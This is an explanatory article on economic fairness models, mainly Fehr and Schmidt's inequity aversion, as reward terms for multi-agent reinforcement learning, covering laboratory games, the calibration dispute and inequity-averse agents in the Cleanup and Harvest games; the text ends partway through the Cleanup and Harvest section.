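# Four models of fairness as reward terms for learning agents: Fehr-Schmidt, Bolton-Ockenfels, Rabin and Charness-Rabin

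## Payoffs, social preferences and reward terms

Economists use formulas called models of social preferences to describe how people weigh others' gains and losses alongside their own. Four have become standard. Matthew Rabin's fairness equilibrium, from 1993, describes people who return kindness for kindness and harm for harm. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's inequity aversion, from 1999, describes people who dislike gaps between their own payoff and other people's. Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels's ERC (for "equity, reciprocity and competition"), from 2000, describes people who care about their share of the total payoff. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's model, from 2002, combines concern for the total, and for whoever has least, with a reaction to bad conduct.

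Economists wrote these formulas to explain what people did in laboratory experiments. Designers of learning agents, which are programs that improve their behaviour by trial and error, have since added such formulas, or close variants of them, to the reward from which an agent learns. They hope that these agents will do better as a group than selfish ones would.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

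In economics, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. A complete description lists the players, the actions open to each, the order of moves, what each player knows when moving, and the material payoff π_i that player i receives at the end. In a laboratory, the material payoff is money. A strategy is a complete plan of action for one player.

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. Under the self-interest hypothesis, a player's utility equals their own payoff, so U_i = π_i. A player has a social preference when their utility also depends on other players' payoffs or conduct. Collins, in *Distribution*, gives the simplest case, an altruist with U_i = π_i + wπ_j, where w is a positive weight on the other player's payoff.

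A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain utility by switching alone. Two groups can play for the same sums of money and have different equilibria, because one group cares about something besides its own money. All the players may prefer some other outcome to the equilibrium, even though each is doing the best they can against the others. For games with several moves in sequence, economists usually require a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is still the best one from every point the game could reach. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

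### Why economists added concern for others

The assumption that people are selfish had experimental support. In the 1950s Vernon Smith found that experimental markets in a standardised good quickly reach the equilibrium for purely selfish traders, and hundreds of later experiments produced the same result. Economists also had a methodological reason to keep the assumption. *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2000) describes a strong convention against explaining odd behaviour by changing assumptions about preferences, since anyone free to pick the "right" preferences can explain anything.

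Small bargaining experiments gradually weakened this position from the 1980s. The games are simple enough that the selfish choice is obvious, and strangers can play them anonymously and only once, so no one can hope to profit later from a good reputation. Someone who still gives up money in these conditions presumably wants something other than money.

The ultimatum game is the best known of them. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum, say $10, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who knows this offers the smallest possible amount and keeps the rest. In practice, most proposers offer between 40 and 50 percent, and responders reject offers below 20 percent with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6, according to the review *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*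 (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006). *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40 percent and a rejection rate of 16 percent. Even when subjects in an Indonesian experiment could earn three months' income, proposers behaved as usual and responders rejected only slightly less often. Culture matters more than the size of the stakes. Across 15 small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the whale-hunting Lamalera.

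Any formula has to explain why responders sometimes reject offers. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deprive the proposer of $8. Neither selfishness nor altruism can produce that choice, since both players lose by it. As Collins points out, the responder must be putting a negative weight on someone's payoff.

Selfish players who are still learning may also produce fair-looking offers in the ultimatum game. In simulations from 1995, Roth and Erev, and separately Binmore, Gale and Samuelson, had purely selfish players learn the game by experience. Rejecting a low offer costs a responder little, so responders are slow to learn to accept. A rejection costs the proposer a lot, so proposers soon learn to offer more, and responders then rarely see the low offers they would have learned from. Play often takes thousands of rounds to come close to the selfish prediction. Fehr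 and Schmidt doubt that this explains human responders, because their decision is too simple for systematic error. It could explain the behavior of trained programs, though, so equal splits between two agents don't prove that either has a reward for fairness.

In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other, unlike the responder in the ultimatum game, cannot reject the division. A selfish dictator gives nothing. Human dictators give between 10 and 25 percent on average, and their two most common choices are giving half and giving nothing. They give well below what people offer in the ultimatum game, so fear of rejection explains part, but not all, of the generosity in that game. Dictators also differ in their preferences. Andreoni and Miller varied how much a token was worth to each player, which separates a preference for equal payoffs from a preference for a large total.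 About 30 percent of their subjects equalised the two payoffs, 20 percent maximised a weighted sum, and almost half were selfish. Engel (2011) pooled the experiments in a meta-analysis, *Dictator games*. Zhang and Ortmann re-examined it in 2014 and found it robust with one important exception: dictators give less when the rules also let them take money.

The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Suppose four players hold 20 tokens each and can put any number of them into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally, so every token contributed returns 0.4 to each player, including the contributor. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free-rider ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. Each token a player contributes reduces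 that player's own payoff by 0.6, so the selfish choice is to contribute nothing.

Burton-Chellew and West's *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* covers 237 such games with 17,940 participants. On average, people started by contributing 49 percent and then gave 2.4 percentage points less each round. Zelmer's *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (2001) found that groups do better when the return per token is higher, when players can talk, and when the same people stay together.

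The usual explanation for the decline is that conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when they expect others to contribute more, cut back after discovering free-riders in their group. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social preferences, beliefs, and the dynamics of free riding*, classified 55 percent of their subjects as conditional cooperators. Chaudhuri (2010), in *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*, reports that conditional cooperators often keep contributions high when they can pay to fine free-riders.

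Burton-Chellew and West think that many players misunderstand the game at first and later learn what pays. To see how confused learners would behave, they had people put virtual money into a "black box" without knowing that other players affected the returns. In groups of three with a return of 0.4 per token, contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent over 16 rounds. In groups of twelve, or with a return of 0.8, they finished just above 50 percent, because other people's contributions obscured the effect of a player's own and made it hard to learn from. Published public goods games show the same pattern, with faster declines in smaller groups and at lower returns. Even when individuals would earn the most by contributing everything, they begin by contributing about 66 percent. Other researchers, who asked subjects in advance how they would respond to each level of contribution by others, classified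 only 4 to 10 percent as confused. The dispute is unresolved, which makes the public goods game weaker evidence for a taste for fairness than a rejected ultimatum offer, where there is very little to misunderstand.

### What a reward term does

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, using numerical rewards. At each step the agent observes part of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards over time, usually r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent doesn't need to be told the rules of the game, because it can learn by trying actions and favoring those that lead to higher rewards.

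When several agents share an environment and each one's reward depends on what the others do, they are playing a game whose material payoffs are the rewards from the environment. If each agent learns only from its own reward, the group can reach the same outcome as selfish players of the public goods game. Researchers have studied this mostly in sequential social dilemmas, which spread the same conflict between individual and group interest over many steps.

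A social reward term is a quantity the designer adds to an agent's own reward, and it depends on how other agents fare or behave. In place of r_i, the learning algorithm receives

r_i + S_i,

where S_i might be a penalty for unequal rewards or a bonus for helping an agent that has helped before. The environment and its rules stay as they were. At each step the training program collects the rewards (and, for some terms, the actions) of the other agents, computes S_i, and passes on the sum. The agent then learns to raise that sum in the same way as it would have learned to raise r_i.

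The shape of the term matters as well as its size. Suppose an agent with the altruist's reward from above has 10 coins to divide in the dictator game. If it hands over x coins, its reward is (10 − x) + wx. Its best policy is to give nothing when w is below 1 and everything when w is above 1. When w is exactly 1, all divisions are equally good. No weight makes an even split the single best choice, although it is one of the two most common choices human dictators make. To produce an even split, the term has to change at or around equality, as the penalty in an inequity-averse formula does.

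Economists infer a utility function from choices people have already made, while a designer writes the reward first and then observes the resulting choices. A poor result may come from the formula or from learning that stops short of the policy the formula rewards most. The designer also has to judge the result by material payoffs, because a high value of r_i + S_i can mean that the agents are doing well or only that the bonus S_i is large.

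### Describing people and building agents

A formula can therefore serve two aims, to describe what people do and to produce agents that behave well. The economists were aiming to describe. Fehr and Schmidt treat all the models in their review as "purely positive theories", which try to explain actual behaviour, and set aside any implications for how people ought to behave. They also limit the claim to experiments in which subjects enter as equals, stay anonymous and receive money, because an equitable division is fairly clear in those settings.

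A model that succeeds at one aim can fail at the other. A model that predicts which ultimatum offers people reject describes their behaviour well, but a program that negotiates purchases with the same term in its reward will reject deals that would have left both sides richer. Rejecting them may be worthwhile if the other side learns to make better offers, as human proposers seem to do when they face a veto, but it only loses money if the other side never adjusts. Conversely, maximising the sum of payoffs describes only about a fifth of Andreoni and Miller's subjects, but it is the obvious reward for a fleet of delivery robots whose owner collects all the earnings.

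Descriptive models must also allow for differences between people, since the same experiment includes both selfish and fair-minded subjects, and much of the outcome depends on how they interact. A designer can give every agent the same weights or deliberately mix them, and does not need to reproduce the proportions found among student subjects.

### Outcomes and intentions

In two of the four models, inequity aversion and ERC, utility depends only on the payoffs. These models therefore predict that a person choosing between two divisions of money will choose the same way however those divisions came to be on offer. Suppose a responder can accept $2 while the proposer gets $8, or reject and leave both with nothing. The predicted choice is the same whether the proposer or a lottery picked that split. Fehr and Schmidt report that experiments by Blount and by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher refute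 this prediction. Whether the proposer had any influence on the split affects people's choices.

Rabin's model adds intentions. Players want to help those they believe meant well and hurt those they believe meant harm, even if they will never meet again. A selfish player in a repeated game may also retaliate, but only to get better treatment later. To judge what someone meant, a player needs a belief about what that person expected to happen. Ordinary game theory doesn't include beliefs in the utility function, so Rabin used an extension called psychological game theory, which does. As a result, a single game can have both a friendly equilibrium and a hostile one, each sustained by what the players believe about each other.

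The simpler version of Charness and Rabin's model depends only on outcomes. It weights the other player's payoff by ρ when one is ahead and by σ when one is behind. The full version adds θ, which changes the weight when the other player has misbehaved.

A designer's choice between a reward term for outcomes and one for intentions depends partly on what the training program can measure. An outcome term requires everyone's rewards. An intention term also requires information about what the other agent could have done instead, and Rabin's version requires some stand-in for what that agent expected.

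### Two test problems

Two small problems make it possible to compare the models on the same ground. All the numbers in them are material payoffs.

Test 1 is a prisoner's dilemma. Players A and B simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

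A selfish player will defect, because defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium for selfish players, and it gives each of them 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

Test 2 has only one decision-maker, who picks between two allocations while the other player has no move.

| Option | For me | For you |
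|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 4 |
| Unequal | 5 | 9 |

The unequal option pays both players more but leaves the chooser 4 behind the other player. Picking the equal option would be Pareto-damaging, meaning that it would leave someone worse off and nobody better off in material payoff. A selfish chooser takes 5 and lets the other player have 9.

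## Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt wrote *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) to explain why people look fair in some experiments and selfish in others. Responders in the ultimatum game turn down money to avoid an unequal split, but traders in laboratory markets accept splits that give one side everything. Most players in the public goods game end up contributing nothing, but the same players contribute nearly everything once they can fine free-riders. Fehr and Schmidt propose that some people are selfish and others dislike inequity, and that the rules of a game determine which type has more effect on the outcome.

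### The utility function

For n players, the utility of player i is

U_i = π_i − [α_i/(n−1)] Σ_j max(π_j − π_i, 0) − [β_i/(n−1)] Σ_j max(π_i − π_j, 0),

where each sum runs over all the other players. The first sum adds up how far i is behind everyone who has more, and the envy weight α_i turns it into a loss of utility. The second adds up how far i is ahead of everyone who has less, and the guilt weight β_i does the same. Dividing by n − 1 makes both sums averages, so inequality doesn't weigh more heavily merely because the group is larger.

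In the earlier public goods example, a lone free-rider ended with 44 and the three contributors with 24 each. The free-rider's average lead is 20, so the free-rider's utility is 44 − 20β. Each contributor is level with two players and 20 behind one, so a contributor's utility is 24 − 20α/3. The model counts only the gaps between a player and others, so a player with a middling payoff attaches no separate value to closing the gap between a richer and a poorer player.

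Fehr and Schmidt require the weights to satisfy α_i ≥ β_i and 0 ≤ β_i < 1. The first condition means that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead by the same amount. They take this condition from a 1989 study in which Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman asked subjects to rank outcomes for themselves and another person. The subjects strongly disliked earning less than the other person. Many also disliked earning more, but less strongly.

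The lower limit on β excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt think such people exist but would hardly change the equilibria of the games in the paper, where they would mostly act like selfish players. The upper limit excludes people who would throw away their own money just to reduce their lead. A player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player when β = 0.5, and is willing to throw it away when β = 1. There is no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will give up $1 if doing so costs the other player more than (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $1.25 when α = 4.

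With two players, the function gives a line with a kink in it. Suppose a player has α = 1 and β = 0.6, and always receives 5. Only the other player's payoff varies:

| Other player's payoff | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 2 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

With player i's own payoff held fixed, utility rises with slope β as the other player's payoff increases, until the two payoffs are equal, and then falls with slope −α. When player i is ahead, utility equals (1 − β)π_i + βπ_j, a weighted average of the two payoffs, so the player behaves like an altruist. When player i is behind, utility equals (1 + α)π_i − απ_j. Explaining why players reject ultimatum offers requires this negative weight on the other player's payoff.

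### Ultimatum offers and dictators' gifts

Let the sum in the ultimatum game be 1 and let the proposer offer a share s of less than half. If the responder accepts, the proposer ends up 1 − 2s ahead, so the responder's utility is s − α(1 − 2s). Rejection gives both players zero. The responder therefore accepts when

s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

A responder with α = 1/3 rejects offers below a fifth of the money, and one with α = 1 rejects offers below a third. The threshold rises with α but never reaches a half. Responders accept any offer of half or more, because they could restore equality only by destroying the whole sum, and with β below 1 their dislike of being ahead is too weak to make that worthwhile.

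Each dollar a proposer gives away reduces the proposer's payoff by one dollar and the gap between the two players by two, so it changes the proposer's utility by 2β − 1. If β is above 1/2, the proposer offers an even split. If β is below 1/2, the proposer wants to give as little as the responder will accept, and a proposer who doesn't know the responder's α must weigh the savings from a lower offer against the risk of rejection. A completely selfish proposer may therefore offer a third of the money or more, so an offer close to half is poor evidence that the proposer is fair-minded.

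The recipient can't reject a dictator's offer, so the dictator's choice depends only on 2β − 1. The dictator gives nothing if β is below 1/2 and half if it is above. But in an experiment that Forsythe and colleagues published in 1994, about 60 percent of dictators gave something between nothing and half. Fehr and Schmidt concede that the data refute the prediction and attribute the failure to the formula's linearity. If each extra dollar of lead caused more guilt than the last, some dictators would give something but less than half. Fehr and Schmidt kept the linear version for simplicity, and argue that a nonlinear one wouldn't change their qualitative results for the other games.

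### Contributions and punishment

Let m be the return to each player per token contributed in the public goods game. Contributing a token costs the contributor 1 − m and lowers their payoff by one token relative to everyone else's. If everyone else is contributing at least as much, this reduces the contributor's average lead by 1, which is worth β. This is the largest benefit a token can bring, so a player with β < 1 − m contributes nothing whatever the others do. In the example above, m is 0.4 and 1 − m is 0.6. A free-rider with β = 0.6 gets 44 − 12 = 32, the same as from contributing.

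Having a β above 1 − m isn't enough to make a player contribute, because free-riders leave contributors behind. Suppose k players free-ride. A contributor who holds back one token saves 1 − m and reduces the envy felt towards the k free-riders, but moves ahead of the other contributors. Contributing remains worthwhile only if

k/(n − 1) ≤ (m + β − 1)/(α + β).

The right-hand side falls as α rises, so cooperation is harder to sustain among people who hate being exploited. When α is at least β, the right-hand side also can't exceed m/2, so with four players and a return of 0.5, one player who is sure to free-ride is enough to bring everyone's contributions to zero. In the experiments Fehr and Schmidt collected, with 1,042 subjects in all, 73 percent of players contributed nothing in the final round.

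High envy benefits the group when players can punish each other. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, players saw each other's contributions and could then pay roughly 0.2 for each unit they removed from another player's earnings. About 80 percent contributed everything in the final round. A selfish player would never pay to punish, but a player with a large α might, because the free-rider is ahead and punishment narrows the gap by taking more from the free-rider than it costs the punisher.

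Suppose one of the three contributors in the example is such an enforcer. The enforcer spends 5 to remove 25 from the free-rider, and both end with 19. The free-rider would have earned 32 by contributing fully, so even a selfish player who expects the punishment prefers to contribute. The threat is credible if the enforcer would rather punish in full than save some of the money. At this price, in a group of four with one enforcer, that requires α of at least 1.5. The enforcer also needs β of at least 0.6 to want to contribute.

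The same game has other equilibria, including one in which nobody contributes. Fehr and Schmidt expect players to settle on full contribution because it is the only outcome that treats all players alike and wastes nothing. This is a plausible guess about people, but it doesn't follow from the utility function, so a group of learning agents trained with that function might not reach the same equilibrium.

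### Why competition makes fair people look selfish

Roth, Prasnikar, Okuno-Fujiwara and Zamir ran a market game in four countries. Nine proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept or reject only the highest offer. Within about six rounds, the responder received everything. Fehr and Schmidt prove that the responder getting everything is the only subgame perfect outcome for any permitted values of α and β, even if every proposer strongly dislikes inequality.

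To see why, suppose the highest offer is 0.8. A losing proposer gets nothing, while the responder gets 0.8 and the winner 0.2. The loser is behind by 1 in total, or 1/9 on average over the nine other players, so its utility is −α/9. If the loser instead bids very slightly more than 0.8 and wins, it gains about 0.2 in money. It is then 0.6 behind the responder, which lowers its utility by 0.6α/9, and 0.2 ahead of each of the eight other proposers, which lowers its utility by about 0.18β. Since β is below 1, the loss from guilt is smaller than the gain in money, and there is less envy than before. The proposer therefore gains by raising the bid, and the same argument applies at every offer below 1.

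A proposer who refuses to compete can't prevent the inequality, because another proposer will win anyway. Competition among responders works similarly. Güth, Marchand and Rulliere had one proposer face five responders, and by the fifth round 71 percent of the responders were willing to accept an offer of zero. If one responder will accept anything, the others can't produce an equal outcome by refusing.

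The result changes when an individual can affect the gap. In gift exchange experiments, workers compete for a job, and the one who gets it then chooses how hard to work. An inequity-averse worker will do more than the minimum if the wage is generous, but not if it is low. Employers therefore gain by paying more than competition requires, and in the experiments they keep doing so over time. So selfish-looking behaviour in a market is weak evidence that the traders are selfish.

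In *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (2005), the Bonn economist Avner Shaked objected that the rules of the Roth game also restrict the responder, who can consider only the highest offer. A sufficiently guilt-prone responder might prefer an offer of half to an offer of everything. Shaked's logic is right, but the responder's β would need to exceed (n − 1)/n. That is 0.9 in a game with ten players, well above any value that Fehr and Schmidt attribute to their subjects.

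### How they chose the weights

Fehr and Schmidt tested whether one population could produce all these results by choosing a distribution of α and β that fitted behaviour in the ultimatum game and applying it to the other games. They set α first, using rejections, and gave 10 percent of people an α of 4 because some responders reject offers very close to half. They judged that another 30 percent insist on at least a third of the money and 30 percent on at least a quarter, and set α to zero for the rest.

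These thresholds determine what a proposer should offer. A selfish proposer does best by offering a third, which is accepted with probability 0.9 and yields an expected 0.60 of the money. An offer of 4/9 is always accepted but yields only 0.56, and an offer of a quarter yields an expected 0.45. The best offer is 4/9 for a proposer with β between about 0.235 and 0.5, and half for one with β above 0.5. About 30 percent of actual proposers offered less than 0.4, 30 percent offered between 0.4 and 0.5, and 40 percent offered half. Fehr and Schmidt chose the distribution of β to match these shares. For the punishment game they also had to decide which α goes with which β, and they assumed that the two are perfectly correlated.

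| Share of people | α | Smallest share accepted | β | Offer as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 4/9 |
| 30% | 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 1/2 |
| 10% | 4 | 4/9 | 0.6 | 1/2 |

With this distribution, 83 percent of groups of five responders contain someone with α = 0, and one such responder is enough to drive the price to zero. In a public goods game with four players and a return of 0.5, only 2.6 percent of groups consist entirely of people with β = 0.6, so almost everyone should contribute nothing. When players can punish, 61 percent of groups contain enough enforcers to sustain full contribution. Fehr and Schmidt considered these figures roughly consistent with the experiments but called the test "rather crude".

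### The dispute over the calibration

Shaked circulated his criticisms in March 2005 in a pamphlet titled *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*. Fehr and Schmidt (2005) rejected all the charges in a reply with the same title, dated one day later, and accused him of misquoting them. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used inequity aversion as a case study to argue that experimental economists should tighten their methods.

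Shaked mainly argued that ultimatum games can't identify the distribution of α and β. A responder's reaction to a low offer reveals something about α, and a proposer's offer reveals something about β. Without data on the same person in both roles, we can't tell how α and β are related across people. Even β is only loosely determined, since a proposer who offers half could have any β above 1/2.

The results depend heavily on the choice of 0.6. The return in Fehr and Gächter's punishment experiment was 0.4, so a player needs β of at least 0.6 to contribute willingly. If Fehr and Schmidt had chosen 0.59, which fits the ultimatum data equally well, their explanation of that experiment would have failed. If they had chosen 0.84, the predicted frequency of the competitive outcome with five responders would have dropped from 83 to 50 percent, because many proposers would have preferred to share.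 Shaked concluded that Fehr and Schmidt had in effect used these experiments to set the parameters, so they couldn't claim to have predicted their results.

He also compared the predicted rate of free-riding, between 97 and 100 percent in most of the public goods games, with the observed 73 percent. He noticed that Fehr and Schmidt described the test more favorably in a later survey, where they wrote that it gave "quantitatively accurate" predictions across many games.

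Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed to find the only distribution consistent with the ultimatum data. They said they had looked for one that fitted, called the test crude, and suggested better experiments. They were happy for their critics to call the exercise a "parameterization". On public goods, they noted that Binmore and Shaked now accepted that the model did no worse than assuming pure selfishness. They also rejected Shaked's earlier claim that they had misused their theorem on contributions, suggesting that a misprinted inequality sign may have misled him. The proof in the 1999 paper supports them on that point.

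Binmore and Shaked also complained that Fehr and Schmidt changed the distribution when new data required it. In three later papers on employment contracts, Fehr, Schmidt and their co-authors used only two types: 60 percent of people with both weights at zero, and 40 percent with α = 2 and β = 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt replied that games with several stages were too laborious to solve with four types, and that they had used the same simplified distribution in all three papers. They defended the model as an incomplete theory that can still be useful. In one of the contract experiments, where employers could pay a voluntary bonus after seeing a worker's effort, the model predicted an average effort of 5.4 and the experimenters observed 5.2. Its prediction for the bonus was much less accurate, at 6.2 compared with an observed 10.4.

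Binmore and Shaked's preferred explanation was that people bring various social norms into the laboratory and the framing of the experiment triggers one of them. Fehr and Schmidt objected that this is compatible with almost any result unless someone specifies the norms in advance. Eckel and Gintis (2009) sided with Fehr and Schmidt in *Blaming the Messenger*, calling the critique "deeply flawed". Binmore and Shaked responded in a short rejoinder, *Experimental Economics*, that neither reply had refuted any of their factual claims. They also denied that they had withdrawn Shaked's earlier criticisms.

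Binmore and Shaked's criticism of the calibration is sound. In their 2009 reply, Fehr and Schmidt don't explain why β should be 0.6 rather than some other value above one half, and the fit to the punishment experiment depends on that choice. The fit is therefore weak support for the model. The criticism doesn't affect the theorems, because they state what happens for whole ranges of α and β.

Researchers have since estimated the weights directly. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean α of 0.467 and a mean β of 0.331. The 1999 distribution implies means of 0.85 and 0.315, so its mean guilt weight is close to the later estimate, but its mean envy weight is almost twice as large. In an earlier version of the analysis, Nunnari reported that the estimates vary a great deal between individuals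 and studies, and depend on the task and the subjects. A designer therefore can't simply look up the human values of α and β. Rival models of fairness can also account for some of the same choices.

### The two test problems

In Test 1, the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the other player cooperates. Cooperating gives both players 3, for a utility of 3. Defecting gives a payoff of 5 and a lead of 5, for a utility of 5 − 5β, so cooperating is at least as good when β ≥ 0.4. If the other player defects, cooperating has a utility of −5α and defecting has a utility of 1, so every player prefers to defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when both players have β ≥ 0.4, and mutual defection is always an equilibrium.

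Under this function, cooperating in the dilemma requires trust in the other player, and envy raises the amount of trust needed. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, cooperating gives 1 more unit of utility than defecting if the other player cooperates and 6 fewer if the other defects, so the player should cooperate only if the chance that the other will cooperate is above 6/7. In the 1999 distribution only 40 percent of people have a β above 0.4, so this player, knowing nothing about the partner, should defect. Moving in sequence removes the difficulty. If B has a β above 0.4 and chooses after seeing A's move, B will copy it, and even a selfish A who knows this will cooperate.

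In Test 2, the equal option gives the chooser a utility of 4. The unequal option gives the chooser 5 but leaves them 4 behind the other player, so its utility is 5 − 4α. A chooser with α above 0.25 refuses the larger payoffs, giving up 1 to prevent the other player from getting 5 more. In the 1999 distribution, 70 percent of people would make this Pareto-damaging choice.

Anyone who would cooperate in Test 1 has β of at least 0.4. Under the restriction α ≥ β, their α is also at least 0.4, so they refuse the larger payoffs in Test 2. Fehr and Schmidt needed this restriction to describe people, but the designer of a learning agent can drop it. This applies to agents like those trained with this function in the simulated resource games Cleanup and Harvest. With β = 0.6 and α = 0, an agent can sustain cooperation in Test 1, still defects against a defector because 1 is better than 0, and takes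 the larger payoffs in Test 2.

Removing envy also removes the agent's reason to resist bad treatment. An agent with α = 0 accepts any positive ultimatum offer and never pays to punish a free-rider. A small α, such as 0.2, is a compromise. The agent still takes the larger payoffs in Test 2 and rejects ultimatum offers below one-seventh of the total, but it won't punish alone in the punishment game, which requires an α of 1.5.

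## Inequity-averse agents in the Cleanup and Harvest games

Fehr and Schmidt's function compares payoffs once, after a game ends. A learning agent may act a thousand times in one game and collect rewards throughout, so its designer must decide when to compare them. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, worked out a way to make this comparison in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network chooses the agent's actions. They tested it in two simulated games, Cleanup and Harvest. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes guilt, in the Fehr-Schmidt sense, as one of the first methods that got agents to cooperate in Cleanup.

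### Earlier agents that bargained once

*Artificial agents learning human fairness* (De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008) had already applied inequity aversion to simpler agents. It used the function unchanged, because each round of its games was a single bargain. In its ultimatum game, the proposer adjusted only the share it kept, over 10,000 rounds of dividing 100 units. The responder didn't learn and rejected any split that gave it negative utility.

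With α = 0.6, the responder should reject anything below about 27 units, and the proposer learned to leave it 27.7 on average. When the responder couldn't reject, a proposer with β = 0.3 kept everything and one with β = 0.7 gave away half. All three results match the formula's predictions.

Learning was harder when two agents made simultaneous demands and got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. The standard learning rule failed in every run, because once both agents were earning zero, their rewards gave no indication of which way to adjust. After de Jong and colleagues changed the rule to favour lower demands in that situation, the agents settled on about 48 each. The reward function was the same in both versions, so the failure came from the learning rule.

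### Dilemmas spread over many steps

Cooperating is a single move in Test 1, but in a longer game it depends on an agent's whole policy. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore define a dilemma by comparing policies. They sort some policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set, play them against each other, and enter the average returns in a two-by-two table like the one for Test 1.

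For the game to be a sequential social dilemma, mutual cooperation must have a higher payoff in the table than mutual defection, being exploited, or an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. Players must also have at least one of two reasons to defect, and in Test 1 they have both. One is greed, which applies when exploiting a cooperator has a higher payoff than cooperating with one. The other is fear, which applies when defecting against a defector has a higher payoff than being exploited.

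A two-by-two payoff table can't represent a game with five players, so Hughes and colleagues used a Schelling diagram. It plots what a player earns by cooperating and by defecting for each possible number of other cooperators. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of diagram to check that its simulated games are social dilemmas.

Hughes and colleagues couldn't write the cooperative and defecting policies by hand, so they trained them in altered versions of the two games. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small reward for the group's success. The resulting diagrams met the conditions for a social dilemma. Both games are also "intertemporal", meaning defection earns an agent the most reward in the short run and the harm to the group builds up later.

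### The rules of the two games

Five agents share a grid for 1,000 steps. Each sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself and can move, turn or fire a fining beam. Collecting an apple gives a reward of 1. A hit with the beam subtracts 1 from the reward of the agent that fired and 50 from the target's. No agent gains what they lose, so each fine removes as much reward as 51 apples provide. A miss carries no penalty.

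Cleanup is a public goods game in which agents contribute time. Apples grow in a field watered by a river some distance away. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples until, beyond a certain level, none grow. The game starts just past that level. Agents can remove waste with a cleaning beam, but they earn nothing for it and have to leave the field to do it. Each agent therefore does better by staying in the field while others clean, but if they all stay, there are no apples to eat.

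Harvest has no river. An apple that an agent picks can grow back, with a chance at each step that depends on how many apples remain within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

In Harvest, an agent that picks every apple in a patch gets them all now, but the patch never grows back. If it leaves some, a neighbour may take them. Cooperation in Harvest means leaving some apples unpicked, whereas in Cleanup it means doing work that earns no direct reward.

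### Comparing rewards over time

The simplest way to use the Fehr-Schmidt function here would be to apply it to the rewards at each step. Suppose two agents take turns earning 1. Their totals are equal after every two steps, and without a penalty each would average 0.5 per step. With α = β = 0.5, the agent that earns 1 loses 0.5 to guilt and the one that earns 0 loses 0.5 to envy, so their modified rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. Each agent then averages 0 over two steps, even though the arrangement is fair.

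Hughes and colleagues instead compare smoothed rewards, running sums in which older rewards count for less. At step t, agent i's smoothed reward is

e_i(t) = γλ e_i(t−1) + r_i(t),

where γ is the discount factor and λ is another number that the designer chooses. The agent then learns from the modified reward

u_i(t) = r_i(t) − [α_i/(n−1)] Σ_j max(e_j(t) − e_i(t), 0) − [β_i/(n−1)] Σ_j max(e_i(t) − e_j(t), 0).

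This formula corrects a misprinted subscript in the published guilt term. It uses the agent's own current reward unsmoothed and uses smoothed rewards only for comparisons between agents. The agents also observe everyone's smoothed reward at each step.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues later used the same games in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018), where they multiplied the old sum by 0.975 at each step. At that rate, a reward loses half its weight after about 27 steps. The table below shows each agent's penalty per step at this rate, with α = β = 0.5, once the sums have settled.

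| | Comparing current rewards | Comparing smoothed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The two agents take turns earning 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One agent earns 1 at every step, the other nothing | 0.5 | 20 |

Comparing current rewards penalises turn-taking as heavily as a monopoly. With smoothed rewards, the monopoly costs about 80 times as much as turn-taking.

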